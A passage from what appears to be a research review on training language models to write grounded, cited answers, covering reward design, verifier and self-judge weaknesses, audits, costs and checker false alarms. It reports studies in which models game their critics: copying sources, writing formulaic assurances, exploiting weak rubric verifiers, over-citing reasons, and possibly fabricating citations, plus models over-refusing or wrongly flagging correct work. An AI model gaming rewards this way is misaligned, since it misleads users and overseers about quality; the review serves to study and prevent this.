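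Changing what the reward measures may work better than adding penalties. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a similar problem with brevity when training Llama-3.1-8B for factual accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 10.9 percentage points but cut detail by more than 25%. Further training with GRPO and a broader reward brought the accuracy gain to 23.1 points, with 23% more detail than the original model. The study measured accuracy rather than support from passages, but it suggests that GRPO need not shorten answers if the reward accounts for detail.

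### Paying only for self-written sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a reward called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages do not support it. Any other sentence earns a credit that depends on *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − (ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5)

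The credit is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.58 when *p* is 0.75, and 1 when *p* is 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore gets much less credit than one with clear support.

ASC also changes the comparison by pooling the sentences from all eight answers and comparing each sentence's credit with the pool's average. If the four supported self-written sentences in the bridge example each earn full credit, they all get an advantage of about +0.7, whichever answer they are in, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one both get −1.4. A sentence that fails any of the three tests always has the lowest advantage in the pool, so training never encourages it.

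### How well the new reward worked

The researchers trained four models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on new questions from those two datasets and on three datasets not used in training, ELI5, ExpertQA and ClapNQ, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They used Gemma-4-31B, which also had no role in training, to judge whether the passages supported each sentence the tested model wrote itself.

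The table shows averages over the five datasets for two of the models. The sentence-level reward scores each sentence separately, as ASC does, but also gives credit for copied and empty sentences. All the trained versions used the drift penalty.

| Model | Reward used in training | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
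| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| | Support | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| | Support with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| | Sentence-level | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| | ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| | Support | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| | Support with copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| | Sentence-level | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
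| | ASC | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations, by a median of 38%. It also raised the number of supported self-written sentences in all 20, by a median of 46%. No other method did both as consistently.

ASC's cut in errors alone is less distinctive, since the other methods had median cuts of 31% to 36%. The sentence-level reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues leave many of that reward's results out of their ranking because they exclude a method wherever copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 percentage points, or answers became much shorter. Under that rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points instead of 3, it had the lowest in only 8. A developer who does not mind some extra copying could therefore get similar reliability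 from the simpler reward, but with fewer supported sentences in the model's own words.

Replacing copied sentences, which are usually safe, with self-written ones does not seem to have made whole answers less reliable. When the researchers counted every sentence, including copied ones, the share of unsupported sentences fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, and neither of the two increases was statistically significant.

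Two human annotators also checked the result. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one self-written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the version trained with ASC, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after training. This is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas Gemma's judgments gave a reduction of 38% for the same model and dataset. The improvement seems real, but the automatic judgments may exaggerate its size.

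It is less clear that readers would notice. When two language models compared whole answers, they preferred ASC's and the original models' almost equally often. Answers from models trained with the ordinary support reward did worse, winning about 43% of comparisons with the originals, counting a tie as half a win. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and the rest were ties.

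The researchers also removed parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, copying rose to 33.3%, above its level before training, and the model wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. The sentences it still wrote itself were about as reliable as before. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences raised the error rate on four of the five datasets.

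### What the new reward misses

The copy test compares only wording, so a close paraphrase counts as self-written. For example, where a passage described Linux as "very much like UNIX" and recently "very popular", the model trained with ASC wrote that it was "very similar to UNIX" and had "gained significant popularity". Pham and colleagues found that near-copies were less common after ASC than before it in 17 of the 20 combinations, so the model does not seem to have learned to copy with small changes. But its typical self-written sentence was no further from the passages than the original model's.

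None of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant. On the California lottery question, the model trained with ASC answered correctly and explained the federal tax rules. It then added a long sentence about taking a jackpot as cash or as yearly payments, which has nothing to do with the tax rate. The sentence was supported and self-written, so it would have earned credit in training.

The test for empty sentences can also go wrong. When asked what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, one model replied, "The series is a fantasy series." This answers the question, but the checker classed it as empty, perhaps because the checker already had that information.

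A more serious weakness is that ASC discourages refusals even when they are right. The original models refused 575 questions, and Gemma judged that the passages did not answer 85.4% of them. After ASC, the models answered most of the questions that the originals had been right to refuse. Only 5.5% of the self-written sentences in these answers were unsupported, but the answers still failed to answer the questions. Gemma rated the original refusal higher in most of these cases and the ASC answer higher in only 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals, but they have not tested this.

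The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently. The researchers repeated ASC two or three times on the Qwen models, and every run lowered the error rate on every dataset. They trained each competing method only once per model, so it is harder to tell how much chance affected those results.

### When readers want quotations

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately encourage copying, arguing that copied text is its own evidence. They prompted models to build answers from the sentences of a passage, then used preference training to favour the best of these over ordinary answers. They selected answers for relevance and fluency as well as support and copying, which should rule out many of the useless answers that plain GRPO produced.

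The models, trained on only 365 questions, scored 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points higher than the best alternatives on FaithEval. The passages in that test contradict established facts, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The result is useful for a developer who trusts the sources completely, but it also shows that such a model will readily repeat false claims from a passage.

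Long et al. and Pham et al. both found that copied text contains fewer errors. They disagree about whether a model should be rewarded for avoiding errors this way, and the answer depends on what the reader needs. A quotation suits a lawyer looking for the exact words of a judgment, but not someone who asks for a simple explanation of it.

Quotations are also quicker to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 people assess seven systems' answers to 480 questions. Paraphrasing the quotations increased the time needed to check a sentence by more than 40%. But people rated the quoted answers as less fluent and less useful. For a question about whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer gave each director's nationality but didn't say whether they were the same.

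These quotations had quotation marks and a link to the source. The copied sentences in Pham and colleagues' examples had neither, so a reader could not tell which words came from a passage. The researchers accept that some applications need verbatim quotation and suggest that an ordinary support reward already provides it. That seems too optimistic, since training with the same reward led Llama-3.1-8B to write "A film was made." A developer who wants quotations would do better to ask for them and use a program to check that the words match the source.

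Even an exact quotation can mislead. Worledge and colleagues describe an answer about property rights in India that quoted a statement from a website, where it appeared in an exam question asking which of several statements were correct. Such cases were rare, at 3 of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers.

The risk is much greater when a model writes a claim in its own words and attaches a quotation as evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 provided verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

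## When a model is judged by itself or by a weak critic

Pham and colleagues' models learned to copy because the support checker slightly favored copied sentences. The damage from a bias like this depends partly on how a system uses its critic. It can use the critic once to revise a draft, use it to choose among many drafts, or train a model on its scores for thousands of steps.

### Three kinds of pressure on a critic

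| Use of the critic | Example | Effect of a mistaken verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One round of revision | RARR's agreement check | One claim gets a bad edit or keeps its error |
| Selection among candidates | Self-RAG's choice of sentences, SelfCite's choice among ten citations | The system prefers candidates that the critic overrates |
| Repeated training updates | DR Tulu's citation reward, the support reward that led to copying | The model learns to write what the critic overrates |

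RARR optimizes the least against its critic. PaLM often judged drafts it had written itself, but it compared them with a snippet from the web, and RARR did not keep rewriting an edit until the check approved it. Self-RAG optimizes more against its critic because it chooses sentences partly by its own grades. Reinforcement learning for citations does so the most. DR Tulu's citation reward was active for about 1,300 steps, long enough for a habit that scores well for the wrong reason to become common.

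An invented example shows why selection can go wrong. Suppose a model writes several answers to a question about the length of the Ellery Bridge, and a critic scores each one. On average, 58% of the answers give the right length and score 0.95. Another 40% contain ordinary errors and score 0.30. The other 2% are wrong in a way that the critic mistakenly scores highly, at 0.99. The system returns the answer with the highest score, so it returns a wrong answer whenever one of these is among the samples.

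| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is right | Chosen answer is an overrated mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |
| 32 | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

As the critic chooses from more answers, the winning score keeps rising, but the chosen answer eventually gets worse. Choosing from four answers helps a lot, because the critic screens out ordinary errors. Choosing from 100 is worse than taking the first answer, because the group almost always includes a wrong answer that the critic scores above all the others.

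The result depends on picking the answer with the top score, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports many systems do. If this critic could only accept or reject answers, and it accepted the right ones and the wrong ones it overrates, about 3% of the accepted answers would be wrong, no matter how many the model wrote.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same flawed critics for both selection and training. Hou tested a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on school mathematics. The original critic was a program that checks the final answer, and Hou either reversed 10% of its verdicts at random or had it check only the answer's format. The table shows accuracy, with two figures where Hou trained the model twice. The columns come from different sets of questions.

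| Critic | Best of 32 answers | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 26.0%, 22.5% |

Random errors removed 43% of the gain from selection but had no measurable effect on training. With 10% of verdicts reversed, a right answer still gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors right answers over many updates. Selection makes only one choice, so the errors can't average out. The format check did badly in both uses because its errors are consistent. It passes a well-formatted wrong answer every time.

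In training, how often a critic is wrong seems to matter less than whether its errors follow a pattern the model can learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar result for code. Incomplete tests accepted many wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but performance on held-out tests differed by only 0.2 points, and the researchers found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the gaps. In the largest persistent gap, all 55 programs they confirmed as wrong were different, so there may have been no single trick to learn. A support checker's preference for copied sentences is much more consistent, so it is easier to learn.

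Few experiments on gaming a critic use source passages, so applying these results and much of the evidence below to grounding is an inference. The exceptions are the copying study, a small test of faithfulness by Rentschler and Roberts, and the results from *GRACE*. The other experiments cover essays, mathematics, medical and scientific advice, code, access rules, and citations written from memory.

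### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested repeated revision without any training in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. The same model acted as author, editing a college application essay, and as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes. They ran five rounds of editing on each of 23 essays written by people, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. Three human annotators scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of edits.

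GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. The two sets of scores clearly agreed only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but the human scores for them were rising by the end.

The shared conversation history seems to have mattered more than the shared model. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which was given each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge based on the same model share blind spots. That may be part of it, but the fresh copy had those blind spots too, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

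A pipeline with several rounds of revision can therefore easily reduce this risk by starting a new conversation for each check. RARR's agreement check already works much like this.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics without using the true answers. After each solution, they gave the same model a separate prompt with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

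log p("Yes" | problem, solution)

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking the accuracy from training with the true answers. But when training continued well beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances instead of reasoning.

They then averaged the generator's own verdicts with those of three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator had learned a style that got favorable verdicts from most of the evaluators.

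Showing the evaluator the correct answer before it judged a solution worked much better, even when the researchers did this for only a small share of training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable at 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%. They think the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. It may also matter that the generator isn't told which questions have known answers, so a style the evaluator approves on other questions sometimes fails.

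Rentschler and Roberts used 1,600 reading-comprehension questions in their test of grounding. They trained one version of the model only on a reward for matching the reference answer. Another version also earned a reward when it judged that the passage supported its answer. On 300 questions from FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict known facts, the first version scored 61.8% and the second 70.4%. On new questions from the training datasets, the second version did worse, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. Rewarding self-judged support can apparently help when the model is also rewarded for matching reference answers. They did not report results for self-judged support alone.

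### Weak and strong verifiers

Many developers use a separate language model as the critic, often a cheap one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that choice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, and a verifier model checked each answer against a rubric for that question, as in DR Tulu's training. The weak verifier was GPT-4o mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers but was not used in training.

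Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, and they weighted criteria by importance.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
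| New credits that were wrong, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Wrong credits may have increased partly because the model was running out of real improvements, so that the verifier's mistakes made up a larger share of new credits. But the medical answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, where their score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much chance affected training.

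The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but they made nearly the same kinds of mistakes. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. Support checkers probably make similar mistakes, such as accepting a sentence when the source supports only half of it.

The strong verifier also could not make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with this verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding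 something undesirable.

A support reward, by contrast, penalises unsupported sentences but does not reward completeness, which is consistent with the very short answers in the copying study.

### Invented citations

Rewards based on human preferences could also encourage models to invent sources, because a rater who doesn't look up a citation can't tell whether it is real. Naboulsi (2026) investigated this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, pre-registering the hypotheses and analysis plan before any model answered a question.

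The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some were about well-known works, some about obscure works, and some about works that do not exist. Twelve open models answered without retrieval. They came from three model lines, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model from each of three stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

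| Models | Plain question | Question with a request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised the rate by 39.5 percentage points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Length does not explain this, because the post-trained rate was only about 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

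The low fabrication rates for base models don't show that those models cite accurately, because they seldom cited anything. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later, behaved much like a post-trained model, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. With that model and two others included, the difference between base and post-trained models was still 41.5 points. The exact rates are less certain, because 22% of the citations that the automatic judge marked as fabricated in a hand-labelled sample were not fabricated.

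Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven cause. The study compared existing models and did not change any model's reward. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, and so supply citations on request whether or not they know any. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, which did not happen.

Much of the rise appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used. This is evidence against reward being the main cause, though some of the training examples may have come from models that other developers had trained with rewards.

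The study gives better evidence about what a careless reward would favour. A simple scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, preferred the post-trained answer in 85.8% of pairs. This fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference depended mostly on citation count. The identifier checks in DR Tulu's and DeepRubric's rewards discourage invented sources.

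### Separate, stronger and held-out critics

A separate critic clearly helps when it only grades or filters text. On grounding tasks, separate checkers did better than Self-RAG's support token and, in VeriCite, than Llama 3's checks of its own statements.

Using a separate critic helps less when the model is trained against that critic. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a fixed evaluator and one that changed along with the generator. With two of the evaluators from other developers, accuracy peaked and then declined. Asking the same critic several times is not a reliable fix either, because its verdicts on one answer are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* explains that a majority vote can make results worse if it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

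Using a stronger critic is the best-supported simple improvement, but a critic's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is safe. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied explanations of access decisions, such as why a system blocked a request. The access rules were programs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measured how often each of several flawed critics preferred the worse of two prepared explanations.

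One critic checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this critic learned to cite more reasons than it needed, and the critic's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact critic, the true score rose to 0.87. Using a language model as the judge did no harm in this setting.

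Citation rewards can have the same flaw, as the overlong citations in the SelfCite experiments showed. Developers could test a citation reward beforehand in the same way, using answers whose citations they know to be correct, missing or unnecessary.

Held-out critics, which play no part in training, can reveal that a model is gaming the reward, but someone still has to act on the result. The panel's scores would have given a developer reason to stop the weak-verifier runs partway through. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrank as the panel's score improved, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and stopped shrinking at about the time the score peaked.

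Held-out critics can make the same errors as the training critic, so developers also need to compare their judgments with people's. In the copying study, human annotators found a smaller improvement than the held-out judge did.

### Audits and known answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that you cannot tell from the records of a training run alone which accepted answers are wrong. If a critic accepts two answers, the training and its records are the same whether both are right or one is wrong, because the critic's verdicts are the same. Finding the error requires information from outside the critic.

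Audits can supply this information. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, with a critic that checked only the last two digits. By the end of training, the critic accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

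This is close to a best case, because the researchers designed the task to have an obvious shortcut and the audits were always right. People could not check a quarter of the answers in a large training run. Even in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, a doctor reviewed fewer than 1% of the accepted claims. The mathematics experiment is more encouraging, because true answers for 1% of prompts were almost enough, but nobody has shown that so few would be enough for grounding.

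Refusals need checking too, because the support checker in the copying study seems to have accepted most of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay a fixed amount *b* for a verdict nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and *r* for an answer that passes a check. If the model's answers pass with probability *p*, answering pays more on average when

*p* × *r* > *b*

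In tests on logic, code and mathematics, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model giving the unchecked verdict nearly every time. If a supported answer earns 1 and the model succeeds 40% of the time, a refusal should therefore earn less than 0.4.

But setting the reward for refusals too low also causes problems. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs faulty. Authored-Sentence Credit, which discourages even justified refusals, had a similar problem. It would be safer to check whether the passages contain the answer than to rely on setting the right reward for refusals.

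Researchers can also use known answers to train the critic itself. The clearest result from a grounding task is in *GRACE* (2026), which trained critics on reasoning steps labelled for faithfulness to a supplied text, then used their scores as an extra reward for Qwen3 models. When only correct answers were rewarded, the smallest model's answers improved but its faithfulness fell, from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one outside judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding the critics' scores to the reward improved both.

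A critic trained once can still fall behind as the generator changes, so a prover-verifier game keeps training the critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to math problems were correct. They rewarded one generator for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and another for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The verifier became harder to fool over time. People working under time pressure became better at checking the first generator's solutions but worse at checking the second's.

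The first generator was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only for accuracy and a second to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check.

A version for grounding would train a support checker on claims already labeled as supported or unsupported, including unsupported claims written to look convincing. Neither paper tests this, and the labels would be expensive because, unlike mathematics problems, the claims don't come with answers. Someone would have to read the county survey to know whether it supports a sentence about the Ellery Bridge.

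## What each approach costs and how it handles bad evidence

Labelled claims, audits and stronger critics all add to the work of searching, writing and checking. Post-hoc revision requires most of this work for every answer, whereas training requires much of it before the first answer and some of it again whenever the developer changes the model.

### The work behind one short answer

Suppose RARR is given a finished four-sentence description of the Ellery Bridge. PaLM tries three times to write questions about the draft, and we can assume this produces six different questions. RARR then runs six searches and takes up to five web pages from each, for a maximum of 30. PaLM checks six times whether the evidence agrees with the draft and makes up to six edits. This adds 9 calls to the large model if the evidence never contradicts the draft (3 + 6) and 15 if it always does (3 + 6 + 6). A much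 smaller model also scores the snippets.

RARR therefore makes nine calls even when the draft is perfect. The computation grows faster than the length of the answer, because every check processes the whole draft. Six checks of a four-sentence answer process 24 sentences in total. An answer twice as long would probably need about 12 checks, which would process 96. Gao and colleagues say their system requires a lot of computation and suggest training a smaller model to do the work, which several of them later did with PURR.

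Self-RAG writes far more than it keeps. For the first sentence, it writes one candidate from each of five passages and keeps the best two. For each later sentence, it continues both surviving versions with five passages each, which gives ten candidates. If it searches before every sentence, the total is

5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35 candidate sentences

and only four of them reach the user. In the algorithm that Asai and colleagues set out, the search depends on the previous sentence, so the two versions need separate searches, or 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 in all. A model that searched only before the first sentence would write 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 candidates. The threshold for searching therefore has a large effect on cost.

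A model trained to cite, such as LongCite, can read its sources and write four sentences in a single pass, but a trained research agent like DR Tulu may search many times before it writes a report.

| | RARR | Self-RAG | Model trained to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Writing and checking | One draft, then 9 to 15 calls | 35 candidate sentences and their grades | One answer |
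| Steps that must happen in order | 8 to 14 model calls | 4 rounds of searching and writing | 1 search, then 1 answer |

The last row matters most to someone waiting for the answer. RARR can run its three question-writing attempts in parallel, and then its six searches in parallel. But each check uses the latest version of the passage, so the checks and edits must run one after another. A developer could shorten the wait by running all six checks at once on the unedited draft and repeating only the ones that come after an edit. Self-RAG can write five or ten candidates for a sentence at once, but it has to choose among them before starting the next sentence.

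These counts don't account for model size. The computation needed to write a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Self-RAG's 7-billion-parameter model can write all 35 candidates with about a ninth of the computation that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, uses to write four sentences once. Self-RAG also has to read up to 35 passages, which narrows the gap.

### How many answers it takes to recover the cost of training

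Considering price alone, training is worthwhile once the savings on individual answers add up to the cost of training:

break-even number of answers = training cost ÷ saving per answer

Suppose an answer with post-hoc revision costs 3 cents, an answer from the trained model costs 1 cent, and training costs $10,000. The trained model saves 2 cents per answer, so it recovers the cost of training after $10,000 ÷ $0.02 = 500,000 answers. That takes 100 days for a service that handles 5,000 questions a day and 500 days for one that handles 1,000.

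If the developer replaces the generator every six months, the smaller service never breaks even, because it has to pay for training again long before it recovers the first $10,000. RARR avoids this repeated training cost because it works on text from any generator.

Some of the training cost does not recur when the generator is replaced. Self-RAG's labels, critic and annotated examples do not depend on the generator, so a new generator needs only the final fine-tuning. If data accounted for $7,000 of the $10,000 in the example, the next generator would cost $3,000 to train and break even after 150,000 answers, which the smaller service reaches in 150 days. SelfCite's preference pairs come from the model being trained, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so most of the work in those methods has to be repeated for a new generator.

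Training on less data can save money, but it made Self-RAG worse. Versions trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples generally performed better the more examples they had. The improvement was largest on PopQA and on citation precision for ASQA, and it continued up to the full 150,000.

The formula also applies only if training replaces revision. If the developer still sends the trained model's answers through a separate checker, most of the saving may disappear.

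### How long citing and checking take

The 2025 comparison of citing while writing and citing afterwards found that different methods were more accurate on different datasets. It also recorded the average time per item, which the table gives in seconds.

| Dataset | Retrieval: while writing | Retrieval: afterwards | Advanced: while writing | Advanced: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 6.5 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 6.1 |
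| LongBench-Cite | 5.5 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| REASONS | 4.1 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| FEVER | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Among the advanced methods, citing while writing is slower than citing afterwards, but CoT Citation reasons step by step before it cites, which probably takes up much of the time. Among the retrieval methods, which are better matched, citing afterwards is slower, averaging 7.0 seconds compared with 4.8. Saxena and colleagues' conclusion that citing while writing is slower therefore holds for the advanced methods but not for the retrieval methods. LongCite, the model trained to cite, took only 3.5 seconds on ALCE and 3.2 on LongBench-Cite, which is consistent with a single pass. None of these methods edits the answer's claims, so the times do not include the slowest part of RARR.

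*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of search time. Its system checks bibliographic references, not ordinary claims. It looks for a real paper that matches the reference, and a language model then compares the two. It can search arXiv, three other scholarly databases and finally the web, and it often stops when it finds a good match.

The researchers tested the system on 982 references to physics papers, after corrupting some and replacing others with invented ones. Retrieval took 8.72 seconds per reference on average, not counting the language model's comparison. Invented references took longer than correct ones (13.03 seconds versus 6.31) because the system has to try more sources before it can conclude that a paper does not exist. The web search added about 3 seconds on average but raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.9%.

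Checking a report with 40 references one at a time would take almost six minutes of retrieval. Unlike the edits in RARR, the references don't depend on one another, so the system could check all 40 at the same time.

### What false alarms cost

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect false bibliographic references. The main test had 513 valid references and 606 false ones, including invented papers and real papers with the wrong authors or venue. Most of the models judged each reference from memory in a single call. The table shows four of these models and one that could also search databases. The prices are estimates from the models' list prices, and the time in the last row comes from a different set of references.

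| Checker | False references caught | Valid references flagged | Cost per 1,000 references | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | At least $0.38 | 1.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 | 7.3 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 | 2.0 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 | 9.2 s |

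Half the references in this test were false, which is far more than in real papers. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure. At that rate, 20 out of 1,000 references would be false, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of them along with 158 valid ones. A person who spends two minutes on each flag would need almost six hours to review them. GPT-5.1 is $1.45 cheaper, but it would flag about 420 references, which would take 14 hours to review.

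Small models also save little work. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters wrongly flagged at least 94% of the valid references, so a person would have to check nearly everything.

In an automatic pipeline, nobody reviews the flags, so a false alarm can damage the answer, as in the audit of cardiology answers. Claims are also harder to check than references because there is usually no single record to compare them with, so the false-alarm rates in HALLMARK are only a rough guide to how often a claim checker would raise false alarms.

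A hosted checker can also change without the developer doing anything. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 went from flagging 7.2% of valid references to flagging 15.4%, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 12.7% to 16.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the hosted service. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. So although a post-hoc pipeline needs no retraining, its developer still has to test the checker regularly.

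### When the evidence is missing

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but did not reduce its false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Real papers are often missing from individual databases, and searches sometimes return nothing because of a technical failure.

To test this explanation, they searched three databases for every reference and compared simple rules for interpreting the results.

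| Rule | False references caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if no database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The evidence was the same each time, so the 15-fold difference in the false-alarm rate came from the rule alone. The strictest rule misses many false references because a real paper with the wrong authors still has a matching title. A better checker would also look for contradictions between the reference and the record.

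Kim and colleagues built a tool that detects false references. When the tool's result was uncertain, they passed the reference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. They developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

The results also depend on how well the searches cover the subject. GPT-5.1, which could call the same tool when it chose, flagged 47.0% of valid references in the main test. In a set of references that ChatGPT had written for short literature reviews, it flagged only 4.5% of the valid ones. Those valid references were all journal articles that the databases covered well.

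RARR, Self-RAG and a model trained to cite handle missing evidence differently. Suppose no source gives the length of the Ellery Bridge, and the model has learned the wrong figure, 420 metres.

RARR leaves the claim unchanged because no evidence contradicts it. The answer's other sentences have evidence, so the user may assume that the figure of 420 metres does too. For this reason, Gao and colleagues recommend marking the unsupported parts of a revised answer.

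Self-RAG normally keeps its best candidate even if none is well supported. The user could then see a length of 420 metres cited to a passage that does not give the length, which is more misleading than no citation. Showing the support grade or discarding unsupported sentences would help only to the extent that the grade is reliable.

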